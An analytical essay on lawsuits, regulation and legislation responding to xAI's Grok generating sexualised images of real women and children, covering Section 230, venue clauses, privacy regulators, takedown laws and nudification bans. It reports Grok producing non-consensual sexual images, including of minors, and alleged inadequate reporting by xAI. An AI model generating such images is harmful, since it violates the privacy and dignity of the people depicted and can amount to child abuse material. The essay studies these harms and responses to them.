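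Three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in March 2026, alleging that someone had used xAI's technology to turn their photographs into sexual abuse material. Two more plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined in July. The five accuse the companies of negligence, defective design, nuisance, producing abuse material and benefiting from sex trafficking. They want money and better safeguards.

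The Wyoming plaintiff, now in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph taken when she was about 11. According to the complaint, xAI sent a single report about her to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, but included none of the pictures and didn't supply the stepfather's internet address despite several requests from officials. If these allegations are true, the company blamed users while it withheld the evidence needed to hold one of them responsible. SpaceXAI didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

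The July complaint also added Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the app used against the Tennessee teenagers allegedly relied on its technology. Stability AI publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run the models. Users can then remove restrictions, and the company generally can't see what they ask for. OpenAI relies on checks on requests and finished pictures, but these are of little use once the model is on somebody else's computer.

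Stability AI still chose what to train on and what to release. In 2022 it filtered sexual material out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and some users complained of censorship. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Annika Martin, alleges that the company removed this protection from later models because "nobody wanted to use their model" with it. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority "categorically wrong" and says it has robust safeguards. A court could accept that the company can't supervise users and still ask whether it should have released a less capable model.

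Nuisance and consumer protection claims focus less on individual pictures. Martin calls the abuse "a scourge on society", and courts have sometimes accepted nuisance claims over products such as lead paint. A practical advantage of Baltimore's suit, filed on 25 March, is that a city can sue without waiting for each victim to discover a picture and come forward. But consumer law mainly protects people from being misled or treated unfairly when they buy something. The colleague depicted in a swimsuit hasn't been misled about Grok or bought anything from xAI, so a judge would have to accept that a trade practice can be unfair to someone who isn't a customer.

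Asato sued in Britain on 3 June over fake sexualised pictures of her. The American tort of disclosing private facts requires the facts to be true, but her claim may avoid that problem. English judges have said the test is whether information is private, not whether it is correct. She could therefore argue that a fake picture of her body intrudes on her privacy even though the details are wrong. This argument would be harder to make about a fake picture of an arrest, because an arrest is usually a public event.

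CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* describes a class action by survivors of child sexual abuse, who allege that xAI trained Grok on recordings of their abuse. Refusing particular edits wouldn't address that complaint because, if the allegation is true, the company used their images before any user made a request.

### Terms of service for people in the pictures

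St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. She said Grok had produced sexual pictures of her, including some based on a photograph from her childhood. The same day, xAI moved the case to a federal court and sued her in Texas. According to Newsday, xAI claimed she had broken a user agreement that required such cases to go to a federal court in Texas.

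St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the agreement was irrelevant because her complaint concerned pictures made of her without her consent, not her own use of the platform. She has lost most of the procedural rulings so far. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026) reported that the judge denied her request for emergency relief in January. He did tell xAI to explain why he shouldn't grant an injunction later. In July a New York judge refused to pause the transfer to Texas of what appears to be the same case, although the plaintiff had asked an appeal court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). In August xAI asked the Texas court to keep its own suit against St. Clair alive.

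Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that a class action filed in California on 23 January accuses xAI of failing to build safeguards although it knew the danger to women and girls. Three of the four current plaintiffs, including one man, had posted ordinary photographs of themselves on X in early January and found altered versions within days. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wanted to pause the case or move it to Texas. The company argued that these three had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI hadn't shown which screens each plaintiff saw.

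The fourth plaintiff, known as South Carolina Roe, isn't alleged to be an X user, so xAI can hardly argue that she accepted its terms. She says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child, and nobody posted the results on X. She learned of them only after his arrest.

Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. On 30 July the court had also let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Without anonymity, people would have to attach their names to the pictures in order to complain about them.

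Even users may not be bound by Grok's terms. In a separate privacy case, another California judge held on 13 August that the terms weren't conspicuous enough on Grok's sign-up page and chat screen to form a contract, according to PPC Land. But xAI points out that three judges in the same district had enforced X's Texas clause, KQED reports.

The clause decides only where a case is heard, but it would be odd if a woman had fewer choices about where to sue because she had an account on the site that spread the picture. When she opened the account, she may have expected disputes about her own posts, but she had little reason to think she was also agreeing to where she could sue if the company's model undressed her in an image.

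### Section 230

American websites are largely immune from liability for what their users post. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", in the words of a ruling on FindLaw. If a user makes a defamatory picture with a desktop program and uploads it to X, the person depicted can usually sue the user but not X.

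The protection covers only information provided by "another" content provider. The act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company can lose its immunity by helping to make the content. When a user gives Grok a photograph to edit and a few words of instruction, xAI's model generates the new body, clothes and pose. On X, the company's account then publishes the result.

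xAI could argue that Grok is a neutral tool which merely carries out instructions, like a website's button for cropping pictures. American courts have generally let companies keep their immunity when they offer such tools. But a crop button adds nothing to the picture. A user who asks for a colleague in a swimsuit doesn't specify the shape of her body or how the cloth falls, and a model that fills in those details seems to create much of what she would complain about. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. Courts needn't follow legislators' later opinions, however.

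Courts have recently distinguished between using AI to make content and using it to manage content. In Bouck v. Meta, a judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in March 2026 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write advertisements. In Suddeth, decided the same month, Meta kept its immunity because the plaintiffs complained about how its algorithms had spread advertisements. The judge later dismissed Bouck anyway because federal securities law overrode the claims, according to Eric Goldman's blog, which covers both cases. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a ruling similar to Suddeth, in which Section 230 protected X from a suit over a suspended account even though X had allegedly used AI to choose which account to suspend.

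If judges apply the same distinction to pictures, xAI would be exposed to liability for making an image of Julie Yukari in a bikini, but probably not for recommending one that another company's model made. The rulings reported so far in the Grok suits concern where the plaintiffs may sue and whether they can stay anonymous, so the question remains open for Grok. Bouck also shows that a plaintiff who defeats the immunity still has to prove one of the claims in the table. xAI may also raise the First Amendment arguments that Mei describes.

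### Regulators and the depicted person's data

Data protection law generally gives rights to the people whose information a company handles, even if they aren't its customers. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal information about her, so the company that edits it may owe her duties directly. Privacy regulators therefore don't need to decide whether Grok is a product or a publisher.

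Canada's privacy commissioner found on 11 June 2026 that Grok's image generation broke Canadian privacy law. That law generally requires companies to get people's consent before collecting or using their personal information, which brings it close to a consent-based design. But the commissioner can't impose fines under it and has to ask a court for a binding order.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for much of the European Union, opened an inquiry in February. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for handling people's data, built protection into the feature and assessed the risks beforehand. The last two are duties to act before anyone is hurt, so a company that took them seriously would have had to consider people like Yukari before it added the edit button.

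In Britain, one regulator may be unable to investigate pictures that another can. Ofcom, which regulates online platforms, began investigating X on 12 January, but said it couldn't investigate pictures made in the separate Grok app because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened investigations into both X and xAI on 3 February. It can therefore consider pictures that nobody posted, such as those South Carolina Roe describes. The European Commission opened an investigation in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

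Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok on 10, 11 and 16 January, without waiting for findings. All three had restored access by 1 February, Malaysia and the Philippines after the company had introduced or promised new safeguards. This was much faster than any of the lawsuits, though X had announced worldwide limits on 14 January and might have made the same changes without the blocks. Blocking a whole chatbot also takes it away from people who use it for harmless purposes such as homework.

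### What the new federal laws cover

Since 19 May 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has made it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate pictures, including realistic fakes, without the depicted person's consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to have a process for removal requests. The depicted person, or someone acting for her, must sign the request, say where the picture is and state in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication. The platform must then remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, enforces the platforms' duties.

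The act would not cover many of the pictures in the Grok surge. It defines an intimate picture mainly by nudity and sexual acts, so it generally excludes a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, or one in which a user has removed her headscarf. The removal duty also doesn't apply to private image generators or require any developer to refuse a request.

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in Congress, would let people shown in sexual fakes sue anyone who knowingly made the fakes in order to share them, or who shared them. The standard award would be $150,000, so victims wouldn't have to prove their financial losses. The Senate passed the bill without objection in January 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives, which had never voted on an earlier version that the Senate passed in 2024. The bill would help someone like Flynn's interviewee Stella, who knew that her former partner was responsible,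 if he shared the pictures or planned to. Because it targets individual wrongdoers, it would help much less if the victim had no idea who made the picture.

### Whether removal works

In a 2024 experiment, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures to X, all of people who don't exist. They reported half for breach of copyright and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 in the copyright group within about a day, but it removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

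The pictures were of the same kind, so the difference must lie mostly in how X handled the complaints. A platform that ignores valid copyright notices can lose its protection from copyright claims, which gives it a strong reason to act. In 2024 no federal law set a deadline for removing intimate images. The experiment was small and covered one site, but it suggests that a platform can remove pictures quickly when delay might cost it money. Repeating the experiment now would show whether the 48-hour rule has had the same effect. The copyright route is useful only to people who own the original photograph.

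A platform can also appear to meet a removal deadline by hiding an image only from the person who reported it. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X on 18 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab, and other accounts asked Grok to sexualise it. She alleges in her complaint that Grok posted pictures of her in lingerie and without her hijab, and others with a slur written on her forehead. She reported the pictures around 2 January, and alleges that X at first left them up, "just hidden" from her but visible to everyone else.

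If that is what happened, reporting the pictures left her knowing less than before and did not stop her audience from seeing them. She went to the police the next day, and about nine days later they advised her to make her account private. Her allegations are unproven, but they show why a regulator should use an account other than the complainant's to check that pictures have been removed.

Her complaint is also relevant to the headscarf request, because she argues that removing the hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization" and targeted her religious identity. A takedown system focused on nudity might remove the lingerie pictures but leave up the one showing her hair, which she describes as part of the same attack.

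Laws against sharing don't seem to discourage the most committed users, such as those on the three forums that Cuevas and Ribeiro studied. People who join such a forum have already decided that the pictures are worth some risk, and may think the police can't find them. The finding is weaker evidence about someone who asks Grok for a picture because he has just seen other people do it.

Reports to the police have similar weaknesses. American companies must report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the center wrote in March 2026 that many reports contain too little information to act on because the law doesn't require more. A company can comply by sending a report that is nearly useless to an investigator. Lawmakers could fix much of this by specifying what a report must contain.

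### Bans on undressing tools

Minnesota's ban on "nudification" goes further than the federal laws because it regulates the tools. The legislature approved it by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. Companies can face fines of $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law was due to start. The court refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. In the second ruling, Judge Donovan Frank noted that xAI didn't dispute the harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also thought that a company facing irreparable harm wouldn't have waited almost three months to sue.

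Neither reason settles whether the law is constitutional. Gizmodo quotes the judge promising to give that question full consideration when he rules on the state's motion to dismiss. The US Justice Department has taken xAI's side, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Mike Masnick says that people can reasonably dislike both Musk and undressing apps and still see real problems with the law, chiefly that it isn't narrowly tailored to those apps.

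Such a law is difficult to write because it must define which tools it bans. The British government announced in January that it would ban companies from supplying tools designed to make intimate pictures without consent. That wording covers an app advertised for undressing people in photos, but the maker of a general image editor could say that it designed the product for ordinary photo editing. If lawmakers instead ban any tool capable of producing such pictures, the ban may cover tools used by medical illustrators and artists, as well as nearly every open model.

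A third approach is to judge a system by its safeguards. In 2026, the European Parliament supported amending the EU's AI Act to ban systems that digitally undress people, except those with effective measures to prevent this. A general image editor could stay on the market if its developer had made a serious effort at prevention, but not merely because it had other uses. Regulators would have to decide how many failures an "effective" system may have. OpenAI's published tests give them a starting point for sexual pictures, but not for edits that its policy doesn't cover.

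### Where the abuse would go

Opponents of limits on mainstream models often reply that abusers will use something else, and many alternatives exist. Most of the editors that AI Forensics tried on Hugging Face would undress a person in a photo. The boys in Almendralejo used a commercial app long before Grok's edit button existed, so no rule for Grok would have protected their classmates.

Other tools for making sexualised pictures already existed in December 2025, but they didn't produce anything like the surge on X. By Genevieve Oh's count, Grok was producing about 85 times as many sexualised pictures an hour as the other leading websites combined. The comparison isn't exact, because many of Grok's pictures showed bikinis while dedicated sites specialise in nudity. Still, most people making these pictures with Grok had evidently not been making them elsewhere at the same rate.

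Grok was easier to use than a dedicated site. It was free at first, and users could see other people's requests, which made it look like a game. Malik, whom Flynn interviewed, began to worry only afterwards. The extra steps on a dedicated site might give someone like him more time to think.

Even determined users seem to care about convenience. According to Martin, a lawyer, police told the Wyoming plaintiff that her stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. This account is indirect, but it is consistent with the numbers.

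Stable Diffusion provides better evidence for the opponents. NPR describes a study by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and other institutions, which found that the filtered version 2 produced a smaller share of sexual pictures than a later version. Version 2 was also much less popular than the versions before and after it. Users of open models could keep running an older version, so the filter may have moved much of the demand without reducing it. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw the old version from everyone.

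Displacement also has to be very bad before it cancels the benefit of a limit. If *s* is the share of blocked requests that users take elsewhere, and *h* is how harmful the resulting pictures are relative to those made on the mainstream service, the limit reduces total harm as long as *s* × *h* is less than 1. For example, if users took 30% of blocked requests to dedicated tools and the resulting pictures were twice as harmful, total harm from these requests would still fall by 40%. At that share, the pictures would have to be more than about 3.3 times as harmful for the limit to increase total harm.

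That could happen for some victims, because a dedicated tool may produce a nude where Grok would have produced a swimsuit. But a picture on X appears below the woman's own post, where her friends and employer can see it. Neither *s* nor *h* is known. Researchers could estimate *s* by comparing visits to the main undressing sites before and after X's January limits, and by asking people who had made such pictures with Grok what they did next.
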